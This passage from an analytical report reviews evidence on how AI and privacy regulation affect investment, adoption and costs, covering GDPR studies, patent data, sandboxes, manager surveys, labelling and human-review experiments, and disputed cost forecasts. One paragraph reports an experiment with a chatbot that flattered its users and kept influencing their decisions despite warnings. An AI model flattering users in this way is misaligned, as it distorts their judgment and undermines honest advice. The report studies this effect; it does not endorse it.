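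The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the total number of new apps, so the missing apps probably included some that people would have liked. If developers could have predicted which apps would succeed, a costly law would mostly have discouraged apps that nobody wanted.

A survey in the same paper provides more direct evidence of cause. Of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These shares are much lower than the headline figures of a third and a half, though they aren't strictly comparable because the survey counted developers, not apps, and left out anyone who had stopped making apps. Still, they suggest that the GDPR had a real effect, but a smaller one than the headline figures indicate.

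### From privacy law to AI law

The GDPR is mostly general law, though people often cite these findings as a warning about AI-specific regulation. It applies to machine-learning models, but also to paper mailing lists organised so that people can look up names. If the GDPR drove away investors and app developers, that is evidence against broad and vague duties in any law, including the laws a light-touch government would rely on.

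Some of the causes of those losses would also apply to the AI Act. Both laws impose costs that are harder for new companies to bear, and both began with general requirements that firms had to interpret for themselves. The delay in the AI Act's technical standards could therefore worry distant investors, as the GDPR's untested principles did.

Other effects of the GDPR would carry over less well to the AI Act. The GDPR raised some firms' costs and also reduced their income, because it restricted the data they could use for advertising. In the German survey, 38% of developers who relied on advertisements reported lower revenue. The AI Act doesn't restrict advertising in that way. It also has a narrower reach, since it imposes hardly any duties for most AI systems, while the GDPR covers personal data, which almost every online business handles.

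The average AI startup might therefore lose less under the AI Act than the average data startup lost under the GDPR. The maker of a CV tool could lose more, because it faces the high-risk duties as well as the GDPR. A single percentage from the privacy studies would probably be wrong for both.

### 4.7 million patent applications

Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation*, argue that the damage EU regulation does to innovation is largely a myth. They looked at three sets of EU policies: the GDPR, the Green Deal on climate, and the AI Act. For each, they used a database of 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office to compare the growth of EU and American patents in the affected technology. They then repeated the comparison for patents they considered higher quality.

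| Growth in patents | EU | US | Gap in points | Gap for "high-quality" patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Privacy technology, after the GDPR** | 22.6% | 47.4% | −24.8 | +26.7 |
| **Green technology, after the Green Deal** | 20.2% | 3.2% | +17.0 | +12.3 |
| **Core AI, after the AI Act's proposal** | 97.9% | 78.6% | +19.3 | +21.8 |

The paper's main finding is that EU patenting didn't fall after any of the three. This refutes the most extreme claims about regulation, but when patents are increasing everywhere, regulation can slow their growth without causing a fall. If EU privacy patents had grown as fast as American ones after the GDPR, there would have been 147 for every 100 before it. There were about 123, or 17% fewer.

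The quality filter reverses that result, so its definition matters. It keeps patents whose applicants come from more than one country or whose inventors come from at least three countries. It would keep a joint application by a French and a German firm but not one by a Californian and a Texan firm. Cross-border patents may well be more valuable on average, but if European firms just worked together more after 2018, the filter would count that as an improvement in quality.

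Tomić and Dragičević also compared the EU with a "synthetic" EU, a weighted mix of other countries that had followed the same path before the GDPR. Privacy technology's share of EU patents ended up 4.6 percentage points below the synthetic EU's. They then ran the same test on each of 11 other countries to see how often such a gap appears by chance. The probability was about one in four, so the test can't establish whether the GDPR did harm.

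The AI result is even weaker evidence about the AI Act. Tomić and Dragičević date the policy change to 2021, when the European Commission proposed the law, and that is the only year of data they have from after the change. The law's high-risk duties still don't apply, so the rise in patents doesn't measure the cost of complying with them. The EU was also spending heavily on chips and digital research at the time. That spending and the regulation increased so closely together that Tomić and Dragičević couldn't separate their effects, so they present the result as the effect of both.

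Patents are an incomplete measure of innovation because they include inventions that nobody sells and miss much of the innovation in software. A company that builds a better CV tool may keep its methods secret, and patent databases don't show when a company abandons one.

### Does regulation explain the research gap?

The EU spends a smaller share of its economy on research and development than the United States does, and the gap grew from 0.82 percentage points in 2005 to 1.40 in 2023. Using data on 33 countries, Tomić and Dragičević attribute only 1.7% of this gap to regulation, with a margin of error from −4.0% to 9.7%.

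That estimate is based on a general OECD index of product-market regulation, which measures how far a country's rules restrict competition. The index doesn't isolate the effects of the GDPR or the AI Act. The estimate is evidence that product-market rules explain little of the gap, but it doesn't rule out a substantial effect of technology law on technology firms.

The shares also add up to more than 100%. Tomić and Dragičević attribute 51% of the gap to fragmented capital markets, 48% to the mix of industries and 34% to public research spending, and explain that the factors overlap. This overlap could hide some of regulation's influence. If strict rules are one reason Europe has fewer large software companies, the calculation counts that effect under the mix of industries. Part of the 12% attributed to venture capital could also be an effect of regulation, since Jia and colleagues found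 that the GDPR reduced American venture investment in Europe.

Correcting these problems probably wouldn't raise the estimate from 1.7% to most of the gap. The result fits Anu Bradford's view that Europe's weakness in technology mostly has causes other than regulation, but it can't show that a particular law had low economic costs.

### The UK's sandbox for financial technology

Governments also create natural experiments when they relax rules. In 2015 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority created the first regulatory sandbox, for fintech firms, which use new technology to provide financial services. More than 50 countries have since copied the idea.

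*Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, compares firms that entered the British sandbox with similar firms that didn't. Because firms entered at different times, the comparison doesn't depend on a single good or bad year for the industry. Entrants raised about 15% more capital afterwards, and their probability of raising any capital increased by 50%, for example from 10% to 15%.

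The gains were largest for small and young firms, and more of the money came from first-time and foreign investors. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less. This suggests that the sandbox helped by reducing uncertainty about the rules. The GDPR findings were almost the opposite, with foreign investors retreating when they couldn't tell what the new law required and new companies suffering most.

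Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, are less sure that firms benefited from the sandbox. They found that firms in the sandbox did better than similar firms outside it, but no better than they had done before entering. This could happen if the regulator had simply picked stronger companies.

But Hellmann and colleagues compared funding for only 38 sandbox firms and 38 matched ones, so a 15% gain would have been hard to distinguish from chance. They also found that after a firm entered the sandbox, more startups appeared in its industry and other startups there raised more money. They suggest that competitors can copy a solution once the regulator has accepted it. If so, comparing sandbox firms with others in the same industry understates the benefit, because the comparison group gained too. Another explanation is that the firms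 that applied were in industries that were already growing.

Neither study shows that fewer rules alone attract more investment, because firms in the sandbox also got advice from the regulator's staff and a sign of official approval to show investors. Financial firms usually need a licence before they can trade, so help getting one is valuable. The maker of a CV tool doesn't need a licence, so it would gain from an AI sandbox mainly if it didn't know how to meet its legal duties.

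### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies covered different firms. Jia and colleagues counted deals with young companies, while patents come disproportionately from established ones. Suppose that in some field startups file 20 patents a year and large companies file 980. If a law cut the startups' patents by a fifth, the total would fall from 1,000 to 996. Researchers who counted patents would find no effect, researchers who counted startup deals might find a large one, and both could be right.

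The choice of comparison also affects the answer. Europe's privacy patents look like a success compared with its own past, but a failure compared with America's. The app study had no unaffected group, so the effects of the GDPR can't be separated from those of Google's clean-up. The Italian studies had good comparison groups but found different results for beginners, partly because one study lasted a few days and another several months.

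The estimated effect of the GDPR also depends on the period studied. American investors' retreat had begun to ease by the end of 2019, so a study of only the first year would overstate the permanent loss of investment. A longer study only partly solves this problem, because the pandemic disrupted investment everywhere from 2020.

The studies also measure costs much better than benefits. Janßen and colleagues found that apps became less intrusive after the GDPR, partly because of an earlier trend, but they did not estimate the value of that change. An app that sold its users' locations and then closed down counts only as a loss in their figures. To judge the law, a government would also need to know what its citizens gained.

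A better test of AI law may be possible once the EU's high-risk duties begin. Researchers could compare makers of high-risk tools that score candidates with makers of exempt tools that only organise CVs, before and after the start date. They could then make the same comparison in the United States to remove any general change in demand for hiring software. Some makers will have adapted early, and others will keep selling older models that escape the duties, so the estimate of the law's effect would probably be too low. Some might also drop the scoring feature in Europe to qualify for the exemption. That would blur the comparison, but it would also be a direct effect of the law, and researchers could count how many makers did it.

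## Randomised experiments: managers, labels and human review

Researchers can randomise what managers read about the law, though not a whole legal system, and then ask the managers what they would do. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024) did this with more than a thousand American managers in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*. The same four researchers give detailed estimates in a working paper, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019).

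They ran the survey online in August 2019 and kept 1,245 managers from healthcare, retail and transport companies with at least 50 employees. Every manager read that early adopters of AI were starting to benefit. Chance determined the paragraph that followed:

- **A general AI law.** This text described the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill then before Congress, as a coming law that would make companies disclose how they build and use AI and report its effects on safety, bias and privacy.
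- **Sector agencies' rules.** Health managers read about plans to approve medical AI before sale, and retail managers about consumer protection hearings. Transport managers read about an agency that wanted to remove barriers to self-driving cars.
- **Existing law.** This text reminded managers that injury law already requires care, and that a company using AI in hiring could be liable under employment and civil-rights law.
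- **A privacy law.** This text described California's new consumer privacy act.

A control group read about AI strategy and concerns over bias, safety and privacy, but nothing about law. All the managers then gave the number of business processes in which they would adopt AI the following year, from zero to "10 or more". The average was 3.4.

| Text | Change in number of processes | 95% confidence interval | Change relative to the average |
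|---|---|---|---|
| **Existing law** | −0.62 | −1.10 to −0.14 | −18% |
| **General AI law** | −0.55 | −1.06 to −0.04 | −16% |
| **Privacy law** | −0.44 | −0.83 to −0.06 | −13% |
| **Sector agencies' rules** | −0.39 | −0.87 to 0.10 | −11% |

### A reminder of existing law also lowered adoption

The existing-law text described only duties that the managers' companies already had, yet it lowered planned adoption by about as much as the general AI law did. Lee and colleagues think managers had paid little attention to existing law and were uncertain how it applied to AI.

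This complicates the claim that relying on existing law leaves companies free to adopt AI, because some of that freedom may come from managers not thinking about their legal duties. If the retail chain bought its CV tool without considering discrimination law, a letter from a regulator explaining that law might deter it as much as a new statute would.

The experiment doesn't show that a new AI law would add no burden. Companies would have to comply with it as well as with existing law, but each manager read only one text, so the experiment didn't measure how much further adoption would have fallen if managers already thinking about existing law had also read about the bill.

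Lower adoption isn't always a loss, either. If the chain decided against a tool that rejects older applicants, the survey total would be one process lower, just as it would if a hospital gave up a useful diagnostic program.

### Which kind of law deters managers most?

Lee and colleagues emphasised that agencies' rules lowered adoption less than a general AI law, and advised regulators to adapt rules to each industry where possible. But they estimated that existing law lowered adoption slightly more than a general AI law did. In a later article, *AI Ethics, Regulation & Firm Implications* (Larsen and Lee, 2022), two of the four researchers said the effect was strongest for the general law and existing law. The abstract of the 2024 journal version doesn't rank the laws.

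Leaving out the ranking was sensible because the differences are small. The estimates for the general law and existing law differ by 0.07 processes, and their order reverses if the researchers don't adjust for the managers' characteristics. The estimates for the general law and the agencies' rules differ by 0.17, which is less than the standard error of either estimate (about 0.25).

The agency result also averages three very different texts. In retail, the agency text reduced planned adoption by about 21%, as did the general law. In healthcare it made almost no difference, although it described the strictest rule in the experiment, approval before sale. Perhaps health managers are so used to needing approval that the news didn't worry them. The transport text was mostly about deregulation, so its result is weak evidence of how managers react to sector rules.

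### More attention to safety, but not to bias

All four legal texts led managers to rate safety and accidents as more important, by about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. The reminder of existing law also raised concern about privacy, but it had almost no effect on concern about racial and gender bias (0.01, with a standard error of 0.11), even though it mentioned liability for hiring decisions. The managers' added caution about AI would therefore not have helped rejected applicants much.

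The managers also divided an imaginary AI budget among six kinds of spending. The general law raised the share for developing an AI strategy by 3.0 percentage points, from an average of about 15%, and existing law raised it by 2.7 points. Most of the increase was taken from training employees and buying AI products. Lee and colleagues say regulation makes firms "think". More planning could prevent a bad purchase or could mean more meetings with lawyers, and the budget shares don't show which.

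### Small firms and a missing exemption

Adoption fell mainly in firms with annual revenue below $10 million. Their managers planned to use AI in about 16% to 22% fewer processes, depending on which text they read. In larger firms the reductions ranged from 2% to 11%, and none was statistically significant. This fits the argument that fixed compliance costs are a greater burden on small firms. The argument applies to existing law too, since the reminder of existing law lowered adoption by 22% in small firms and 10% in large ones.

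However, the bill in the general-law text would have covered only firms with at least $50 million in annual revenue or personal data on more than a million people. The text didn't mention these limits, so many managers of small firms were reacting to a law that would have exempted them. The result is weak evidence against laws that exempt small firms, although managers outside the experiment may also hear about a law without hearing about its exemptions.

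### Intentions in 2019

The experiment measured what managers said minutes after reading a paragraph. In practice, managers would have months to ask a lawyer, watch competitors and find out whether compliance was easier or harder than expected. Lee and colleagues wrote in a September 2019 draft that "AI regulation" reduces adoption, but by November they had changed this to the more accurate "information about AI regulation". In their Brookings summary, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the researchers also acknowledge that they studied intentions, not behaviour.

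The sample may also be unusual. About 77% of the managers said their companies already used machine learning, while the share of companies with any AI given in the introductory text they had just read was 47%. The survey predates ChatGPT by more than three years. In 2019, adopting AI usually meant a deliberate project with a budget, whereas an employee can now paste CVs into a chatbot without asking anyone. A manager's plans probably have less influence over that kind of adoption, so the percentages shouldn't be used as forecasts for 2026.

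### Do labels on AI content protect people?

The experiment with managers is about the burden of law. Other experiments test whether the safeguards in AI laws work, including the labels that the EU and many American states require on some AI-made content.

Labels do affect who people think wrote a message. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Without a label, only 31% thought AI had written it. Among people told that the author was an AI or a human expert, about 95% believed the label.

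But knowing the author hardly changed the messages' influence. The messages raised support for the policy by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI label changed that effect by 0.1 points compared with no label (confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). The label therefore probably didn't reduce the persuasion, and could have reduced it by at most about a fifth. The messages were factual arguments and the label described the author as an "expert" AI, so a plainer label on an emotional message might have a larger effect.

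Labelling a text as AI-generated can make people doubt its accuracy without changing their support for the policy it discusses. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, gave a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article about a universal basic income. Half of them saw a version that ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. Those readers rated the article's accuracy 0.16 points lower on a five-point scale and were less interested in the policy, but they supported it just as much. They were no more worried about online misinformation in general.

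Labels also affect how people judge unlabelled content. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), 1,354 people in the EU and the United States judged whether social media posts were true. Each post paired a true or false claim with an AI-generated or human-made image. A control group saw no labels.

- **False claims with AI images:** people correctly rejected 84.9% of them when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't.
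- **True claims with AI images:** people believed fewer of them when labels were in use. The odds ratios in the study imply a fall of about five percentage points.
- **False claims with human-made images:** people were more likely to believe these when other posts had labels. The odds ratios imply that correct rejections fell by about three points.

Participants seem to have used the label as a sign that a claim was false, and its absence as a sign that a claim was true. Suppose a feed contains 100 false posts with AI images and 100 with ordinary photographs taken out of context. With labels, a typical user would spot about three more of the posts with AI images and about three fewer of those with ordinary photographs. If most false posts used ordinary photographs, users would spot fewer false posts overall with labels than without them.

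Telling people what a label means may not solve this. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which warnings on disputed content made unmarked items more credible, even after participants heard how the warnings worked. Incomplete labelling adds to the problem. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, people who saw AI images with their labels missing were more likely to believe the false claims beside them. A labelling law could therefore make it easier for someone who ignores it to deceive voters.

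Labelling may disadvantage people who are honest about using AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites studies in which labelled posts attracted less engagement. A labelling law therefore needs a way to detect unlabelled AI content, or it will mainly burden the people who obey it.

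Disclosure by chatbots has a similar limit. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people used a chatbot that flattered them. A basic notice that it was AI had no detectable effect, presumably because most people already knew they were talking to a machine. A warning about the flattery lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but did little to reduce the influence of its advice.

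Labels can still be useful, because people may reasonably want to know where an image came from whether or not it changes their beliefs. In the image experiment, 76% of those who saw labels wanted them on real platforms. The evidence that labels protect people against deception is much weaker.

### Does a human reviewer catch the mistakes?

The EU's AI Act and Colorado's new law both rely on people to correct automated decisions. The experiment closest to the use of the CV tool is a 2025 University of Washington study in which Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates for 16 occupations. Without AI, or with recommendations that favoured no race, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one race, people chose candidates of that race up to 90% of the time.

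The participants were not professional recruiters and no real jobs were at stake. The candidates were also similarly qualified, so following the AI seldom meant choosing an obviously worse one. But biased screening can also escape notice in real hiring when candidates are similarly qualified, because each choice looks reasonable on its own.

In the earlier example, the CV tool passed 300 of 1,000 younger applicants and 210 of 1,000 older ones, an impact ratio of 0.70. If the two groups were equally qualified, the tool wrongly rejected 90 older applicants. A reviewer who reversed one in ten of those wrongful rejections would raise the ratio only to 0.73, and would have to reverse a third of them to reach 0.80.

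Expertise reduces the harm from wrong AI advice but doesn't eliminate it. In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were correct 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had received AI training worked on six cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those with error-free advice.

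Both studies used far more wrong advice than a good system would give. This was necessary to measure deference, but it exaggerates the overall damage. On the other hand, rare errors may be harder to catch, because a reviewer who has seen 500 correct answers has little reason to check the next one.

Reviewers can also add bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people assessed defendants awaiting trial. Showing them an algorithm's risk score widened the racial disparity in their decisions under some conditions. Reviewers' deference to an algorithm can also fade. The same work cites a non-randomised study of Kentucky judges, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits.

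A 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. People added most when they were better than the AI at the task alone. A reviewer is therefore most useful with information the system lacks, such as the bookkeeper's explanation of a gap in her career, and much less useful with only the CV and the score.

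How well human review works also depends on its design. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) notes that people can rely too much on algorithms even when they formally make the decision, and describes interfaces that try to make them think first. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that such interfaces reduced reliance on wrong AI advice, for example by asking for a decision before showing the AI's answer. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so an employer that lets its recruiters choose the software may end up with a less effective design.

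The AI Act requires developers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. This is a modest goal that a company could meet with a training slide. A regulator could test the review itself by inserting applications that the tool has wrongly rejected and counting how many of those rejections the reviewers overturn.

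## Cost forecasts and surveys

The most quoted figures in the debate over AI regulation are forecasts of what a law will cost. Two forecasts for the EU's AI Act, €31 billion over five years and about €1.5 billion a year, are based on the same study, which the European Commission ordered before it proposed the law.

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, first estimated what it would cost for one AI system to meet five planned requirements. The team came from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies. They assumed that a typical custom system costs €170,000 to develop, citing price guides on the websites of software and marketing firms. They then listed the tasks the requirements would involve, estimated the minutes each would take, and priced the time at €32 an hour, which came to €10,977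 per system. Extra staff, software and security tests added €18,300, for a total of €29,277 a year, or 17% of the assumed development cost.

To get from one system to the whole EU, they needed four more numbers:

- A market research firm's forecast implied that the EU would spend €66.3 billion on AI in 2025, which would buy about 390,000 systems at €170,000 each.
- Firms would do some of the work without a law. Renda and colleagues assumed that the IT industry already did half of it and that other industries would partly catch up, which cut the 2025 cost by 36%.
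- They assumed that 10% of systems would be high-risk.
- Each high-risk system would also need a conformity assessment, meaning a check that it meets the requirements. They put the cost at €16,800 to €23,000, mostly for an outside examiner.

| | Cost to the EU in 2025 |
|---|---|
| **All AI systems, full cost** | €11.4 billion |
| **Minus work firms would do anyway** | €7.3 billion |
| **High-risk systems only (10%)** | €0.73 billion |
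| **Plus conformity assessment** | €1.45 billion |

### Where the €31 billion came from

The larger total comes from *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021), which the Center for Data Innovation published. The center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which Tech Monitor describes as a pro-industry American think tank. Mueller also predicted that the law would reduce AI investment by almost 20%.

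His total can be reproduced from the study's figures for all AI systems at full cost, which add up to €31.3 billion for 2021 to 2025. Counting only high-risk systems and excluding the cost of work firms would do anyway lowers the five-year total to €2.4 billion, or €4.4 billion with conformity assessment.

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), by the same researchers as the study, made both of these objections. It added that Mueller had treated whole industries, such as education and finance, as high-risk, while the law covers only particular uses within them. Mueller defended his figure in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), saying that it took into account the cost of quality management systems, the internal procedures a developer must have to keep its products compliant. That is hard to reconcile with the €31.3 billion figure, which includes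 no such cost.

CEPS is right that €31 billion is not an estimate of what the proposed law would have cost. The timing was also wrong, because the high-risk duties still hadn't begun at the end of 2025. The law had not yet required firms to spend anything on those duties, although some had started to prepare.

The lower total isn't a measurement either. Changing one assumption at a time, and keeping the rest of the calculation as it was, gives these totals for 2025:

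| Changed assumption | Total |
|---|---|
| **None** | €1.45 billion |
| **5% of systems are high-risk** | €0.73 billion |
| **35% of systems are high-risk** | €5.09 billion |
| **Firms would do none of the work anyway** | €1.87 billion |
| **Staff cost €48 an hour** | €1.81 billion |
| **The AI market follows a lower forecast** | €0.69 billion |
| **Every developer assesses its own system** | €0.85 billion |

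The share of high-risk systems affects the cost estimate most, and nobody had measured it. The Commission expected 5% to 15%, while the 35% is Mueller's estimate of the share of the economy in high-risk industries. The €32 wage is also doubtful, since companies told the researchers it was too low. But the study probably overstates the cost of outside examiners, because the final law lets developers of most stand-alone systems assess their own systems.

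Renda and colleagues left out some costs, including outside lawyers and delays in bringing a product to market. They also multiplied the annual cost by the number of systems developed that year, so if a developer pays someone to monitor a system for five years, their estimate would seem to include only one year of that expense.

### What a small developer would pay

The biggest cost left out of the €1.45 billion is the quality management system. In a press article that ITIF excerpted, Commission staff said that including it would be "misleading" because most AI developers already had one. Renda and colleagues estimated that a developer with 100 employees and no such system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and get its first product approved, and then €71,400 a year. If 5,000 firms had to do this, the initial cost would be €1.0 billion to €1.7 billion, about as much as the study's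 total for 2025.

Those figures come mainly from one expert at the electronics company Philips, who based them on medical devices. About a third of the initial cost is for outside audits and reviews, most of which the maker of the CV tool could avoid by assessing its own product. The 2026 amendment also lets small and medium-sized firms use a simpler quality management system.

Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, the press release for his report, said that a typical small or mid-sized firm deploying a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000. CEPS called this too high and suspected that he had added the top set-up cost to the annual cost. But the original study had also added the two, and gave €401,450 as the upper limit for the first year. Mueller's mistake was to apply the figure to firms that deploy AI. The duty to have a quality management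 system falls on developers, so the retail chain that buys the CV tool would pay for one only through a higher price for the tool.

The large figures are still cited, although they have been disputed. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), an article by the head of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, repeats the €31 billion figure in its headline but never explains it. It also says that a firm with 50 workers faces initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000, and cites the 2021 study for the lower number. In that study, €319,000 is the upper estimate for a firm of that size.

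The article puts the cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year. This matches the 2021 study's figure for the world in 2025, before conformity assessment, though DIGITALEUROPE may have reached it some other way. The study's equivalent figure for the EU was €0.73 billion.

Bonefeld-Dahl's better evidence is a story about a manufacturer whose production kept stopping at night because animals set off its safety barriers. The manufacturer developed an AI camera to tell animals from people, but dropped the project after looking at the AI Act's requirements. None of the totals includes the value of abandoned projects like this one. One case can't show how common such projects are, and Bonefeld-Dahl doesn't name the company.

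### Estimates for the 2026 amendment

When the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act in November 2025, it estimated the savings but did no separate impact assessment, because it considered the changes technical. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that businesses would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs:

- €222.75 million from no longer having to ensure that staff understand AI
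- €68 million to €204 million from later dates for the high-risk duties
- €2.5 million from extending small firms' privileges to somewhat larger ones

More than half of the estimated savings came from removing a duty that has little to do with high-risk systems. The European Commission wanted to remove that duty for companies, but the final amendment only weakened it, so the actual savings are probably smaller. The savings from delaying duties will end when those duties begin. The Commission's separate estimate of €5 billion in savings by 2029 covers its privacy, data and cybersecurity proposals as well as AI.

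Niestadt also reports that the Commission admitted several costs in its original impact assessment could be too low. That assessment put the maximum for companies at €10,000, about a third of what Renda and colleagues estimated for a single system. So although Mueller's total was far too high, the Commission's own figures seem to have been too low.

### Colorado's 40,000 jobs

*Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025) forecast that Colorado's first AI act would leave the state with about 40,000 fewer jobs and nearly $7 billion less economic output in 2030. The Common Sense Institute, which calls itself non-partisan and "a leading voice for free enterprise", published the forecast in August 2025, six months before the act was due to take effect.

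For the forecast, Young and colleagues assumed that the act would raise production costs by 1% in six industries: finance, housing, healthcare, education, insurance and legal services. They used REMI, a commercial model of regional economies, to calculate how this increase would affect prices, sales and hiring. They chose 1% partly because they had little data, and partly to show that even a small burden could do a lot of damage. The model estimates the effects of a 1% rise, but it provides no evidence that the act would have caused one. In a model like this, halving a small cost increase roughly halves the predicted job losses.

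They called 1% "highly conservative", but another part of their report suggests otherwise. There they assumed that complying with the act in personnel decisions, such as hiring, would cost $99.4 million a year across nearly all industries, and their model projected a loss of 1,480 jobs in 2030. At the same rate, a loss of 40,000 jobs implies compliance costs of about $2.7 billion a year. That would pay for 27,000 compliance officers earning $100,000 each, in a state with around three million jobs. Industries differ, so this is only a rough check, but 1% of an entire industry's costs is a lot for a law that covered only certain decisions made with AI.

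Their forecast for technology companies depends just as heavily on one choice. They used a finding that the average venture capital deal in the EU shrank by 39.6% after the GDPR. Applying this to Colorado's venture capital gave a forecast loss of 764 jobs in 2030. They then cut the growth of the whole technology sector by about 40%, and the forecast loss rose to 30,359 jobs. The venture capital research provides no basis for that second step, since most of the sector's output doesn't come from newly funded startups.

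Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, extended the forecast to the whole country. They said that applying Colorado's requirements nationwide could slow small businesses' AI investment by 0.17% and lead to the loss of 92,000 jobs. They don't explain how they arrived at 0.17%.

Colorado has less than 2% of the American population, so scaling up its forecast loss of 40,000 jobs would give a national loss of more than two million. Some of the gap between that number and the national forecast is reasonable, because a firm that moves to Utah to escape a Colorado law takes jobs from the state but not from the country. But the two forecasts start from different assumptions, so the national figure doesn't confirm the one for Colorado.

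Crenshaw and Richards gave a still larger number, up to 713,000 jobs. They based it on a 1% fall in productivity that they said the Common Sense Institute "projects" for Colorado. Young and colleagues had taken that 1% from a Florida think tank's study and described it as an assumption.

Nobody can test these forecasts, because Colorado replaced the act before it took effect. The state's actual employment in 2030 won't show whether the employment forecast was right.

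### The missing benefits

None of these forecasts includes a value for harm prevented. Renda and colleagues described the risks of AI at length but calculated only costs. Young and colleagues mostly left out costs to consumers, though they wrote that "surely residents also will bear costs". The Chamber's figures are for lost jobs and output.

A forecast of costs alone can help a government choose the cheaper of two equally effective rules, but it can't show whether either is worth having. A break-even calculation would be more useful. Suppose the maker of the CV tool spends €29,277 a year on the AI Act's requirements, and a wrongly rejected applicant loses a chance worth €2,000. The requirements pay for themselves if they prevent 15 wrongful rejections a year. That is few for a tool that screens thousands of people, and the number would still be fairly small if the cost were several times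 higher. But the calculation doesn't show that the requirements would prevent any wrongful rejections, and the evidence on human review is a reason to doubt that spending on oversight alone makes a firm's decisions fairer.

### Why firms say they don't use AI

If fear of regulation were the main reason firms don't use AI, non-users should say so in surveys. Their answers depend a good deal on which firms a survey covers.

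The EU's statistics agency, Eurostat, coordinates a survey that asks firms why they don't use AI, but only if they have considered using it. In Germany's results for 2024, about seven in ten of these firms gave lack of knowledge as a reason. Unclear legal consequences came second, at nearly six in ten, and more than half named data protection. Firms could give several reasons.

Fewer than one in five German non-users had considered AI at all, so unclear legal consequences were a stated obstacle for only about a tenth of non-users. The survey is therefore weaker evidence that law is a major obstacle than it first appears.

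The survey's questions also don't name the AI Act. Its example of an unclear legal consequence is liability for damage caused by AI, which mostly falls under general law, and the data protection answer largely concerns the GDPR. A government that relied only on existing law would leave both worries in place. An AI statute might reduce the worry about legal consequences if it were clear, but would add to it if it were vague.

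Surveys of a wider group of firms produce a different ranking. In the winter of 2023–24, the US Census Bureau asked businesses with no plans to use AI for their reasons, and by far the most common was that AI didn't apply to what they did. In an official British survey for 2023, 39% of firms cited difficulty finding a use for AI, 21% cited cost and 16% cited skills. These surveys predate the AI agents of 2026, and a firm that saw no use for a chatbot then may well see a use for AI now. As more firms do, more will reach the point of asking a lawyer, so legal worries could become a more common reason for holding back.

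Surveys by organisations with a stake in the subject are harder to use. Crenshaw and Richards report that 65% of American small businesses worry about the cost of conflicting state laws, that a third would scale down their use of AI if they faced rules like Colorado's and California's, and that another fifth would be less likely to use it at all. The Chamber was campaigning for Congress to override such laws. In EY's *European AI Barometer 2025* (2025), by contrast, 61% of respondents expected the AI Act to have a positive influence on their own organisation. EY also has an interest, because it is a consultancy that advises companies on compliance.

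Both surveys asked for predictions about rules that few respondents had dealt with. Firms can't easily know what they would do, and those that dislike a law have a reason to exaggerate its effects. The official surveys are better evidence because they ask why a firm isn't using AI now. But a manager who ticks "lack of expertise" may be thinking of the expertise needed to comply with the law.

### What the public wants

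Most people in rich countries say they want AI regulated. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 58% of American adults were more worried that their government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% were more worried that it would go too far. In a British survey published in March 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% about two years earlier.

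Support for AI rules depends on the question. In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, 97% of Americans agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. When the question included a tradeoff, 80% wanted to keep such rules even if AI developed more slowly as a result. But slower development is painless for most people. No pollster asked whether they would give up a job or pay more for insurance, the kinds of effects the Colorado forecast describes.

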